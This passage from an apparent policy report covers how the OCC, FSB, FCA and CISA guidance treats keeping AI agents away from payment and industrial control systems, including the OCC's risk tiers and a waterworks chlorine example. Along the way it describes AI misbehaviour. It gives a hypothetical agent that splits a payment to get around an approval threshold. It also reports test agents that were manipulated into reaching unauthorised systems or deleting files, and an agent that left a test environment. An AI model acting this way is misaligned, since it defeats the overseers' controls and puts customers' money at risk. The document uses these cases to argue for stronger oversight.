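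Crowell & Moring report that the OCC also warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". A reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop an action, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). High volumes of approvals can undermine that, as can monitoring that leaves too little time to step in. An officer who approves 300 payment instructions at four seconds each has the authority to stop a payment, but she lacks the time and probably the information.

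A bank may therefore have to show that human review actually takes place. Crowell & Moring expects that banks relying on human oversight to justify a lower risk rating will need records of approvals and interventions.

### Boundaries that an examiner can test

The component on permitted use comes closest to a test of separation. Before a bank deploys an AI system, and again after any material change, the OCC suggests that it may document the following, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises:

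- what the system is designed to do, and what it is not designed to do
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it could take
- when a person may need to review its work or suspend it

Mayer Brown quote the OCC's suggestion that a bank state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". An examiner cannot test a general description such as "helps the payments team with invoices". The bank could instead state that the AI may read invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes and may place a payment instruction in the approval queue. It could also state that the AI may not edit the supplier file and must refer an invoice to a person if the supplier's account number has changed. The examiner can then ask the bank to log in with the AI's account and try to edit the supplier file.

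If the attempt fails, the bank has evidence of architectural separation, at least for that file. Calling the AI "advisory" would not give the examiner that evidence.

The OCC goes further for activity outside the approved purpose, which a bank or examiner may regard as "a control failure even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose the invoice AI notices a mistyped digit in a supplier's account number and corrects it in the supplier file. Even though the correction is right and the supplier gets paid, this is a control failure, because an AI that can change the number to a correct one can also change it to a fraudster's. The SEC took a similar view of Knight, finding that its violation of the market access rule began more than a year before the loss.

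Breaches that look reasonable are also the hardest to notice, because nobody complains when a payment arrives. Crowell & Moring therefore advises banks to consider whether they can compare a log of what the system did with a record of what it was allowed to do.

#### When the use changes but the software does not

A bank might approve a language model for internal research, where analysts use it to summarise conditions in the restaurant trade. Over a few months, loan officers start reading the summaries before deciding on restaurant loans, and then quoting them as reasons for refusal. The model now influences who gets a loan, but a check of its credentials would find nothing new, because the software is the same and still has read-only access.

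The OCC says a use that a bank has approved for internal research "may warrant additional review" before it becomes customer-facing or relevant to decisions. Such review is a useful addition to separation, which limits what an AI can change in a bank's systems but not how much people rely on it.

Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority, its access to customer information or its ability to execute transactions may alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same. Some of these changes come from vendors, who can alter what a product does without the bank seeing it clearly. A bank's accurate statement that its AI has no means to act may therefore become false after the next update.

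### Three uses and the four tiers

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into four tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, impact on customers or finances, autonomy, sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, including whether the model is the bank's own or a supplier's. The OCC does not prescribe a formula for combining the factors or a fixed set of controls for any tier. The table condenses the version of the method that Crowell & Moring reproduces.

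| Tier | Typical profile | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly and at least partly autonomously; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
| 2. High | Acts directly, or gives advice that carries great weight; a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; customer messages initiated by an agent; disposition of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
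| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4. Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools; code assistance; general questions from employees |

#### An internal drafting aid

An AI that tidies up staff emails and policy documents and receives no customer data belongs in Tier 4. This is a fairly safe inference, because the OCC lists internal productivity tools in that tier, but the OCC mentions internal drafting only in its comparison with the simple agent and does not assign it a tier. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

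The OCC's examples put the same aid in Tier 3 if staff use it to summarise documents for credit memos. The AI still only writes text for a colleague to read, but that text now informs a lending decision.

#### A credit recommendation that staff nearly always follow

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. The OCC places AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2, whose profile includes advice that carries great weight. The OCC does not say in its example how often staff follow the advice, so any conclusion that depends on how often they do is an inference.

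Requiring a loan officer to approve every decision may not be enough to place a bank's lending system in Tier 3, because the Tier 3 profile also calls for limited sensitive data and a reversible outcome. A loan file is full of personal financial information, and an applicant refused by mistake may lose the house to another buyer before anyone corrects the error.

A stronger argument for moving the use to a higher tier is that the officer's approval may be only a formality. The AI would then in effect be making the credit decision, and the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1. The AI would have an executing role in practice, even though it has no access to the lending system.

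A high follow rate does not prove this on its own. Suppose loan officers follow 980 of 1,000 recommendations and override 20, and a second team then assesses the same applications without seeing the AI's answers. If the second team finds 25 bad recommendations, including all 20 that were overridden, the loan officers are doing their job. If it finds 200, they have let through at least 180. The follow rate is 98 per cent in both cases, so an examiner would need the second team's results, or something like them, to decide between Tier 2 and Tier 1.

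Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the explainability factor as whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for its legal obligations. One such obligation is the adverse action notice, in which a lender tells an applicant why it refused them. If the officer followed a recommendation that nobody can explain, the bank will struggle to write an accurate notice.

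#### An agent that releases fraud holds

A fraud hold blocks a payment or account that looks suspicious. The OCC puts the release of fraud holds in Tier 1. If an agent releases a hold by mistake, the money can reach a thief's account within minutes, and the bank may never recover it.

This agent may not need a credential for sending payments, because the customer, or a thief posing as the customer, has already submitted the payment and only the hold stops it. The agent is inside the execution perimeter even if it only has permission to change one entry from "held" to "released".

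If the AI only recommended release and a trained member of staff made the decision, the use would probably drop to Tier 2. This is an inference from where the OCC places money-laundering alerts, which involve a similar judgement about suspicious activity.

The placements, with their sources, are as follows.

| Use | Tier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid with no customer data | 4 | Inference from the OCC's "internal productivity tools" |
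| Drafting aid that summarises documents for credit memos | 3 | OCC's example |
| Credit recommendation with real review | 2 | OCC's example |
| Credit recommendation that staff approve with a nominal click | 1 | Inference from the OCC's "real-time credit decisioning" |
| Recommendation to release a fraud hold | 2 | Inference from the OCC's money-laundering example |
| Agent that releases fraud holds | 1 | OCC's example |

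### Separation lowers scrutiny but is not a baseline

Separating AI from the systems that execute will usually lower the scrutiny its use receives under this framework. The Tier 4 profile rules out direct action, Tier 3 is for decision support, and every example in Tier 1 involves an AI that acts. Steptoe places particular importance on the distinction between an autonomous action and a recommendation that a person meaningfully approves.

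An AI that only advises on loans is in Tier 2, the same tier as an agent that contacts customers on its own initiative. Keeping an AI outside the execution perimeter may therefore move it out of Tier 1, but not below Tier 2 if its advice strongly affects someone's finances.

An AI can cause some of the harms that concern the OCC without any access to the bank's systems. The framework specifically mentions hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) about fees, rates, account status or policies. A chatbot with read-only access can wrongly tell a customer that an overdraft is free, and the customer learns of the error when the charge appears. The OCC suggests limiting what the AI may tell customers automatically, verifying statements when more is at stake, and correcting errors promptly. After a failure, a bank may identify all the customers affected, assess the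 harm to each and have someone independent verify that it has put things right.

AI can also affect a live system through the code it writes. A coding assistant may have no access to the live payment program, but a developer can copy its code into that program, where it runs with the program's credential. This may be why the OCC lists code assistance twice in its examples, in Tier 4 as a general tool and in Tier 2 for changes to internal code or data access. Crowell & Moring note that New York's financial regulator took a similar position in May 2026, when it advised that secure practice may include extra testing, validation and human oversight of AI-generated code before it goes live.

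The framework does not make separating AI from the systems that execute a baseline standard. The OCC lists autonomous payment agents and real-time credit decisions as critical uses without telling banks to avoid them, and it says it supports the "reasonable adoption" of AI. It also says higher-consequence uses "may warrant" tighter restrictions on autonomy. A bank could respond by separating the AI from the payment system or by leaving it inside and relying on other controls. Greenberg Traurig mentions least-privilege permissions, rate limits, kill switches, tested fallback procedures and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when something looks wrong.

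A bank could not achieve complete separation by limiting only its own AI, because customers have agents too. If a customer gives an agent their banking password, the agent can make payments even if the bank's own AI cannot. The OCC distinguishes customers' agents from those a bank's suppliers provide. Some banks restrict access by customers' agents, while others are rewriting their customer agreements.

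It is unclear who bears the loss when a customer's agent pays the wrong person. Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, may apply. But Crowell & Moring say giving an agent access does not by itself settle whether the customer authorised the transfer. The law behind the rule also limits how far a contract can waive consumers' protections, so banks may find it harder than the retail trading platforms did to leave the whole loss with the customer.

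### "May", "could" and the force of the framework

Mayer Brown calls the OCC's language "largely permissive" because the framework describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The firm is describing the wording, not criticizing it, and connects it with the OCC's long-standing practice of not singling out particular technologies. The other law firms' analyses don't criticize the wording either. The closest published criticism is American Banker's complaint about the April guidance, which still partly applies. Bankers now know which questions examiners may ask about generative and agentic AI, but not which answers would be good enough.

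There are sensible reasons for the permissive wording, since banks differ greatly, the technology is changing quickly, and a fixed list of controls could soon be out of date. But the wording also means that even the overarching principle, that control intensity "could" increase with the consequences, requires nothing. A bank could control its payment agent no more strictly than its drafting aid without contradicting it.

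Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners can still use the framework when they evaluate a bank's AI. Their response to any weakness depends on a different rule, which took effect on 2 November, two days before the framework appeared. Examiners at the OCC and FDIC may now issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to address, only for an actual violation of banking or related law or for an imprudent practice that meets the rule's test of material financial risk. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that this makes it harder to issue formal criticism and leaves more of the responsibility for managing risk with the banks.

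If an examiner finds that the invoice AI can edit the supplier file, although the bank's purpose statement forbids it, this may count as a control failure under the framework. But departing from the framework does not by itself justify a matter requiring attention, so the examiner would have to show a violation of law or a material financial risk. At a large bank, an AI that handles $50,000 invoices might not meet that test. An agent with access to the bank's wholesale payments more plausibly would, and the examiner would not have to wait for a loss.

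Under existing law, the bank remains answerable for the outcome whether its AI advised or acted. According to Greenberg Traurig, outsourcing the AI generally does not change this, even if the AI is built into another vendor's product. The framework is less definite about accountability within the bank, where the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. By contrast, the market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year.

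## The Financial Stability Board's practices for AI agents and the replies to them

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote its practices for adopting AI for financial firms of every kind, in any country, whereas the OCC wrote its framework for examiners of US national banks. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. In the draft, it suggested that firms could stop AI agents from reaching payment systems directly, which comes close to architectural separation.

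The FSB cannot bind anyone. Its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers twelve practices as a "menu" and says they are not intended as an international standard. It does "strongly encourage" boards and senior managers to refer to them, and it reminds firms that they must still comply with local law. The final practices are also voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four of them cover governing the whole firm, and eight cover managing each use of AI from its first assessment onwards.

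Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the work, according to the FSB's press release for the draft (FSB, 2026). The FSB cites MAS and regulators in Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada as examples of authorities that support AI adoption but want strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially where the risks are high. A firm could meet these conditions whether its AI advises or acts.

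### Controls on agents in the June draft

The FSB put most of its proposals for agents in Practice 10, on human oversight, and Practice 11, on cyber security. It presented the controls as steps that financial firms take, and did not rank them or say how many a firm should adopt. The table applies the main controls to the AI that handles invoices in the payment example.

| Control in the draft | Applied to the invoice agent | Does it keep the agent outside the execution perimeter? |
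|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions, and actions that need a person's approval | The agent may not edit the supplier file and must ask before paying a new supplier | Only if another system enforces the limits |
| Limits on the outside systems an agent can reach, until the firm is confident that it is safe | The agent only reads documents for the first six months | For six months |
| Human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value | Two officers approve any payment above $10,000 | Not for smaller payments |
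| No direct access to payment systems, with a person carrying out the transaction | The finance officer sends every payment | Yes |
| Least privilege | The agent gets the minimum access its task requires | Depends on the task |
| Audit trail of the agent's transactions | The firm can reconstruct what the agent did | No |
| Kill switch | Staff can halt the agent | Not until somebody uses it |

Only one of these controls amounts to architectural separation by itself. The FSB describes it as "restricting direct agent access to payment systems (requiring human intermediation for execution)". The human requirement makes it stricter than separation, because it would rule out the rule-release design, in which an ordinary program checks the instruction and sends the money without human involvement. The memo and human-release designs would satisfy it.

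Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task requires, but the firm still has to decide whether that task should include execution. An agent that only drafts payment instructions does not need a payment credential, so under least privilege it would not get one and would stay outside the system that executes payments. But if the firm decides that the agent's task is to pay invoices, the minimum access includes the credential.

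The value threshold suggests that the FSB expected some firms to let agents make smaller payments by themselves. The FSB also treats separation as a stage that may end, since a firm limits an agent's access "until" it is confident in the agent. This is much like Hsu's gates between the phases of AI use.

The FSB moves further from separation in its advice on cyber security, where it suggests that firms consider using advanced models or agents for autonomous cyber risk management, including parts of software updating and patching. An agent that can patch the payment program is inside the execution perimeter, because it can change the code that sends the money. The FSB's reason is that attackers with advanced AI can find and exploit a weakness faster than before, so a firm may have less time to repair it. Orton made a similar argument for letting an AI defend a water supply. A firm could therefore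 follow the FSB's suggestions by barring its invoice agent from the payment system while letting its security agent rewrite that system's code.

### Why a person cannot approve every step

The FSB's draft described six forms of human oversight. The FSB thought human-in-the-loop might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it described "human-in-command", in which a person decides how much autonomy the AI has, sets its guardrails and manages its overall effect. IOSCO's similarly named "human-in-control" is nearly the opposite, since the AI cannot act on any recommendation.

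The FSB had practical reasons for looking beyond individual approvals. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB noted in its draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them.

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to process a batch of invoices and gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one mistake. A finance officer who spent ten seconds checking each step would need 50 minutes. If she checked only the finished payment instructions, she would save most of that time but could miss that the agent had matched an invoice to the wrong delivery note at step 40.

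Part of the FSB's answer was to have one AI system monitor another and alert people when something looks wrong. This can help if the two systems fail in different ways. If both run on the same model and read the same delivery note, they may both misread it. The FSB makes a related point about testing, saying that comparing an AI's output with another system's is most useful when the other system provides a different perspective, for instance by using different data or methods.

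It adds that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring. This is straightforward for the firm but harder on the individual, who may have to answer for a step that no person saw. Under human-in-command, that person is in the same position as the finance director who approved the payment rules.

In a speech at Sintra in 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also doubted that a human can approve every action an agent takes. She raised the possibility of kill switches that work across a whole market. The European rules on algorithmic trading require each firm to be able to cancel its own orders. That is of limited use if the agents of forty firms react to the same false report by selling the same bond, because each firm sees only its own sales and may not realise that anything is wrong. A market-wide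 switch would stop all forty firms, but it would also stop firms that were trading to reduce their risks, so somebody would need the authority to use it and enough information to know when.

Where people still approve individual actions, the FSB wants them to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. If a firm judges its finance officer by how many invoices she clears in an hour, for example, she has an incentive to approve whatever the agent submits. The FSB suggests measuring the quality of such decisions instead, and investigating cases where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

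### How the final report changed

The FSB ended its list of practices for agents by proposing that, as firms use more agents, they adapt their human resources processes to treat them as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some practical value because firms already know how to give a new employee an identity, limited access and a manager, and to remove that access when the employee leaves. The IAPP used a similar comparison to work out what an organisation should decide before an agent starts work.

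The FSB removed the phrase from the final version. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, which carries a Reuters report, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Suppose the invoice agent is told to clear the backlog by Friday and to get a person's approval for any payment above $10,000. It could split a $50,000 invoice into six payments of about $8,300 and follow both instructions. An employee would probably recognise this as evading the rule and know that she could lose her job for it. If the firm relied on the agent to understand the purpose of the limit as an employee would, it could pay the $50,000 without anyone's approval. One containment measure that would catch this is a limit in the payment system on the total paid to each supplier.

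An agent's role can also change faster than an employee's. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that confirmed in March that its agent could not make payments would need to check again in April if somebody had connected the agent to another system.

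The FSB also strengthened its advice on approvals. CNA reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that the FSB calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. CNA adds that several incidents had worried policymakers, including the July incident in which an OpenAI agent left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

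A risk-based trigger is better than a fixed amount, because a $5,000 payment to an account opened yesterday may deserve more attention than a $50,000 payment to a supplier of ten years. How well it works depends on what detects the risk. If the agent decides whether a payment is unusual enough to need approval, a mistake about the payment can also lead it to skip the approval, which is the same weakness as in the ticked delivery box. The trigger is more reliable if the payment system applies it, using the bank's record of when the account was opened.

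The best evidence for enforcing limits outside the agent comes from a case study of a large life insurance company. DIGIT reports that during the company's tests, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents were not authorized to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The agents' instructions did not prevent these attempts, so the company needed another way to block them. This was one company's test, and DIGIT does not report how often the manipulation worked, but the case shows that instructing an agent to stay within its role is a poor substitute for restricting its permissions.

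### What the respondents wanted

The FSB (2026) published replies from respondents including the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, insurers' associations, technology companies and private individuals. Many of them would gain or lose depending on how the practices are worded.

JPMorganChase supported the FSB's decision to focus on outcomes and to match the practices to the risk and effects of each use of AI. As a large bank, it has the staff to design its own controls and would benefit from the freedom to do so. Its preference is also reasonable, because a bank can follow a rule about architecture and still get a bad outcome. For example, it could remove its agent's payment credential and still pay the wrong supplier because an officer approved what the agent wrote. The drawback of judging by outcomes is that an examiner may discover a bad design only after it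 fails, whereas anyone can check beforehand that an agent lacks a permission.

AI and Blockchain Development, which proposed the layer of policy checks around the AI discussed with the payment example, wanted something outside the AI to decide whether an action may go ahead. Companies that build such layers would find more customers if the FSB recommended using them. The life insurer's tests still support the argument, because a manipulated agent cannot reliably check its own authority.

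Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, argued that the FSB had framed Practice 10 "entirely as an internal control matter", covering how a firm monitors its own agents but not what happens when an agent's action affects a customer's rights over a payment. It asked the FSB to list liability to outsiders for agents' unauthorised actions as a separate category of risk. A consultancy that advises on risk has an interest in firms recognising more kinds of risk, but the gap is real. If a bank's agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the audit trail will show what the agent did and the kill switch will stop it from doing it again, but neither determines whether the customer gets the money back.

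The final version remained voluntary and flexible, as JPMorganChase would have wanted, although the FSB had proposed that from the start. DIGIT says the revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, but does not mention liability to customers. The new approval triggers partly address the vendors' argument, because a firm has to define in advance when an agent must stop and ask for approval. However, the firm could still write those triggers into the agent's own instructions.

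### The Financial Conduct Authority and the move from informing to transacting

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, assumes that AI will act. When it set up the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, it said that AI would assist people and also "initiate transactions, and execute decisions within agreed parameters".

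On 19 October 2026, four days after the FSB's final report, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice and draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and its programmes for testing AI. A joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had found that 86 per cent of firms were using AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

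Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the paper contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. The law firm's summary also reports that firms using AI responsibly choose systems and architecture to match the sensitivity of the use and its security needs. This finding comes close to separation but leaves the choice of architecture to each firm. A bank might reasonably decide that its payment agent needs a separate release step and that its meeting scheduler does not.

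The FCA's scope includes AI that does not execute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer list tools "used by staff to support decision making" among those the paper covers, so a firm cannot avoid the FCA's attention by calling its AI advisory. The firm is responsible for the outcome whether its AI advises or executes. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's message is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models.

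The FCA is more definite than the OCC about who within a firm is accountable for AI. The OCC says that a bank "may" identify accountable executives, whereas The Paypers reports that the FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and getting expert help where they need it.

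The FCA also found firms that had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them. The National Law Review says that when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. This could happen even with a tool that only advises. If a lending assistant starts advising a bank to refuse customers it should accept, a loan officer who notices the pattern needs someone to report it to and someone with the power to suspend the tool.

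#### Advice that leaves nobody to answer for it

Keeping AI away from execution does little to protect people who take financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The Paypers reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, but that only 40 per cent of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on advice from such tools. The chatbot may have no connection to any brokerage. A user who follows its advice and buys the wrong fund through a trading app makes the trade themselves and bears the whole loss.

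The FCA has asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. These would tell users that they bear the risk, but would not make anyone else responsible for the advice. The FSB's draft went a little further for decisions by financial firms. Its six forms of oversight included "contestability", which lets customers appeal against an AI's output, and it gave the example of an applicant who suspects that a loan was refused because of bias. An appeal helps someone whom a recommendation has already harmed, and it is equally useful whether an AI or a loan officer entered the refusal.

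#### The FCA's expectations for agents

In November, the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator worries most about agents that act for people as well as inform them, for example by making payments, taking out loans or choosing investments, and that can do so very quickly and in large numbers.

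This is close to the line between an advisory and an executing role. Under the FCA's approach, a firm whose agent crosses that line must work out which of the agent's activities legally require authorisation, meaning the FCA's permission to carry on a regulated business, not approval of a payment. Albu reports that some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may evolve in ways that bring them within regulation.

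A shopping assistant might start by comparing credit cards and, after an update, apply for one on the user's behalf. The company behind it may think of itself as a technology business, but the new feature could make it a regulated one. A regulator could then examine the company, whereas the user of a general chatbot has only a disclaimer.

The FCA plans further work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agentic finance. The Paypers says the framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, all of which remain unclear when a customer's agent pays the wrong person. The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. An agent's blocked attempt to reach a payment system could count as a near miss, and reports of these attempts would show how often the limits on agents are needed.

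### Separation as an option for payments

Neither the FSB nor the FCA requires firms to keep AI outside the systems that execute. The FSB came closer in its draft, which suggested that firms might prevent an agent from reaching the payment system directly. But this was one of several voluntary controls, and another, a value threshold, would let an agent make smaller payments. CNA's and DIGIT's descriptions of the final version don't mention the payment-system control.

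The final report describes human oversight as "critical", but a firm can increase oversight without separating the agent from the systems that execute. It could leave the payment credential with the agent and instruct it to ask an officer before paying. That would give the firm a trigger and a human approval, but an agent like those in the life insurer's tests might be persuaded not to ask.

The FCA lets firms choose the architecture and focuses on who is responsible for the result. A national supervisor that wanted to require separation for payments could start from the FSB's draft wording, but it would have to make the rule itself. It would also have to decide whether an ordinary program may release a payment or whether a person must, as the draft wording implies.

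## Guidance that keeps AI out of industrial control systems

Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or changes a physical process, such as the controllers in a power station, a waterworks or a factory. When a waterworks controller accepts a wrong command, a pump speeds up or a valve closes, whereas a wrong command to a bank's computer changes a ledger entry. The execution perimeter here is the boundary around the equipment that can move something and the accounts and networks that can send it commands.

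On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security agency published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Seven other bodies signed it: the National Security Agency and the FBI in the US, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety and treat cyber security as a separate subject.

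### Which AI the agencies place outside

The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into levels, from the machinery up to the office. The table applies it to a waterworks.

| Level | In a waterworks | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Chlorine sensors, dosing pumps | None, but the devices supply data for training models |
| 1. Local controllers | The controller that sets a pump's speed | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
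| 2. Local supervision | The operator's control screen | Models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3. Site-wide supervision | The store of past readings | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5. Business networks | Office computers | Language models, agents and analysis of exported data |

Language models and agents typically belong at levels 4 and 5, outside the control network. But a predictive model that balances loads from inside a local controller is within the execution perimeter, and the agencies say modern controllers already do this. According to a CyberScoop commentary, the guidance presents AI as an adviser, a description that fits language models much better than it fits these controllers.

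AI can also arrive inside equipment that a plant buys for other reasons. Some devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to require vendors to disclose these features, to ask whether the device can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over switching the AI off. Otherwise, a waterworks that keeps its own language model in the office could buy a pump controller with a built-in model and an outside connection.

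### Sending data out without opening a way in

If a model in the office were given an account on the control network to read plant data, anyone who took over the model could use that account to enter the network.

The agencies prefer "push-based" designs, in which the control network sends data out and the AI has no standing access to fetch it. A push on its own may not be enough, because an ordinary network connection carries traffic both ways once open. For data that must reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and a holding area where the operator can audit what leaves. The strictest form of one-way transfer uses hardware with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no message can travel back whatever the software does.

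None of this was new in 2025. The agencies refer readers to an earlier set of principles for operational technology, which Australia's agency released with US and other partners (CISA, 2024). They present the push-based design as a way for operators to maintain their existing network separation. Several companies that contributed to the AI guidance, including Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, sell network security products, so they benefit from advice to separate networks, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on them.

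One-way transfer does not keep the transferred data confidential. The guidance warns that network diagrams and safety documents have lasting value to attackers, and that collecting operational data in one place can help someone plan a more precise attack. A plant could therefore block every command from its AI system and still have that system leak information that would help someone sabotage the plant.

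### Firm and conditional passages

The agencies state that any action under their document is voluntary, but the strength of its advice varies a good deal.

| Subject | What the agencies advise | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and safety decisions | They "almost certainly should not" make them | Close to a prohibition |
| Falling back | Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation | Firm, with no exceptions listed |
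| Responsibility | "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety" | Firm, but names nobody |
| Push-based design | "Encourage" it, and "prefer" it | A preference |
| One-way transfer | Use it where data must reach business networks | Conditional |
| AI in active control | "Limit" it where no person is in the loop | A restriction, not a ban |
| AI that updates control logic | Add safety thresholds, other sensors or points where a person can intervene | Assumes that some operators will allow it |

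The agencies justify the near-prohibition by saying that language models can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions. They add that a hallucination could give operators false information to base decisions on, so they recognise that the problem remains when the model only advises. But the near-prohibition covers *making* a safety decision, so a plant could comply with it while its operators accept every recommendation.

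Falling back to manual operation depends on people as well as equipment. Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so the agencies suggest training them to check its output against other instruments and their own senses. An operator who last calculated a chemical dose by hand three years ago may not be able to use manual mode well.

### A chlorine dose and three layers

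Suppose a waterworks adds chlorine to river water. Impurities use up some of the chlorine, and the rest keeps the water disinfected on its way to customers. On an ordinary day the impurities use up 1.2 milligrams per litre, so a dose of 2.0 leaves 0.8 (these figures are invented). The plant sets the dose as follows.

1. **Data out.** The control network sends flow and river-quality readings through a one-way link to a model in the office.
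2. **Recommendation.** The model calculates a dose and shows it on a screen that has no connection to the controls.
3. **Entry.** An operator decides whether to accept the dose and types it into the control system.
4. **Hard limit.** A separate device at the pump caps the dose at 4.0. Neither the model nor the control system can change its setting.

| What goes wrong | What stops it | What can still happen |
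|---|---|---|
| An intruder takes over the model and tries to command the pump | The one-way link | The intruder can show the operator a false recommendation |
| The model recommends 20 instead of 2.0 | The operator, who should see that it is absurd | If she enters it anyway, the limit holds the dose at 4.0 |
| The operator mistypes 2.0 as 20 | The hard limit, in part | The plant doses at 4.0, twice what it needs |
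| An intruder gets into the control network by another route and sets the dose to 20 | The hard limit, in part | The same |
| After a storm, the model recommends 2.0 when the water needs 3.3 | None of the three | Water leaves the plant with no chlorine in it |

The limit makes a large error smaller without correcting it. Like a broker's pre-trade limit, it checks only the size of a command, not whether the command is right.

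In the last row, the storm has washed dirt into the river, and the impurities now use up 2.5 milligrams per litre. The river sensor has clogged, so the model still receives yesterday's readings and recommends yesterday's dose. That dose is half the limit, so neither the limit nor a minimum dose of 1.0 would block it. The operator has entered the same dose every day this month.

*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), research by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, calls failures like this "plausible but wrong". Adelard expects them to go unnoticed until they affect other parts of the plant, and warns against assuming that an operator will step in.

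Tightening the limit would make things worse. A cap of 2.5 would keep the dose closer to normal on ordinary days but block the 3.3 that the water needs after a storm. Adelard makes the general point that, in safety-critical uses, strict enough restrictions can remove any advantage the AI had over conventional equipment.

A better fourth layer would be a chlorine sensor at the plant's outlet, wired to an alarm that does not depend on the model or the river sensor. Because it would measure the result of the dose, it would detect missing chlorine whether the cause was the model, the operator or the pump. This is the same remedy as taking the delivery status from the warehouse's records in the payment example. If the alarm also closes the outlet valve, the plant is protected even when the operator is busy.

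#### When the advice is an alarm

Much of the AI in the guidance issues warnings rather than setting doses. The agencies tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the number of real faults. Even a low error rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a model checks 100 machines once a day, and 10 real faults occur in a year. If it wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of checks, it produces about 365 false alarms a year. Even if it catches all 10 faults, only about one alarm in 38 is real.

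The model has no access to any control, but its false alarms can still cause an unnecessary shutdown if staff believe them, or a missed fault if staff have learned to ignore its alarms. The guidance lists both downtime and operator error among the effects of false alarms.

### Nuclear regulators and independent protection

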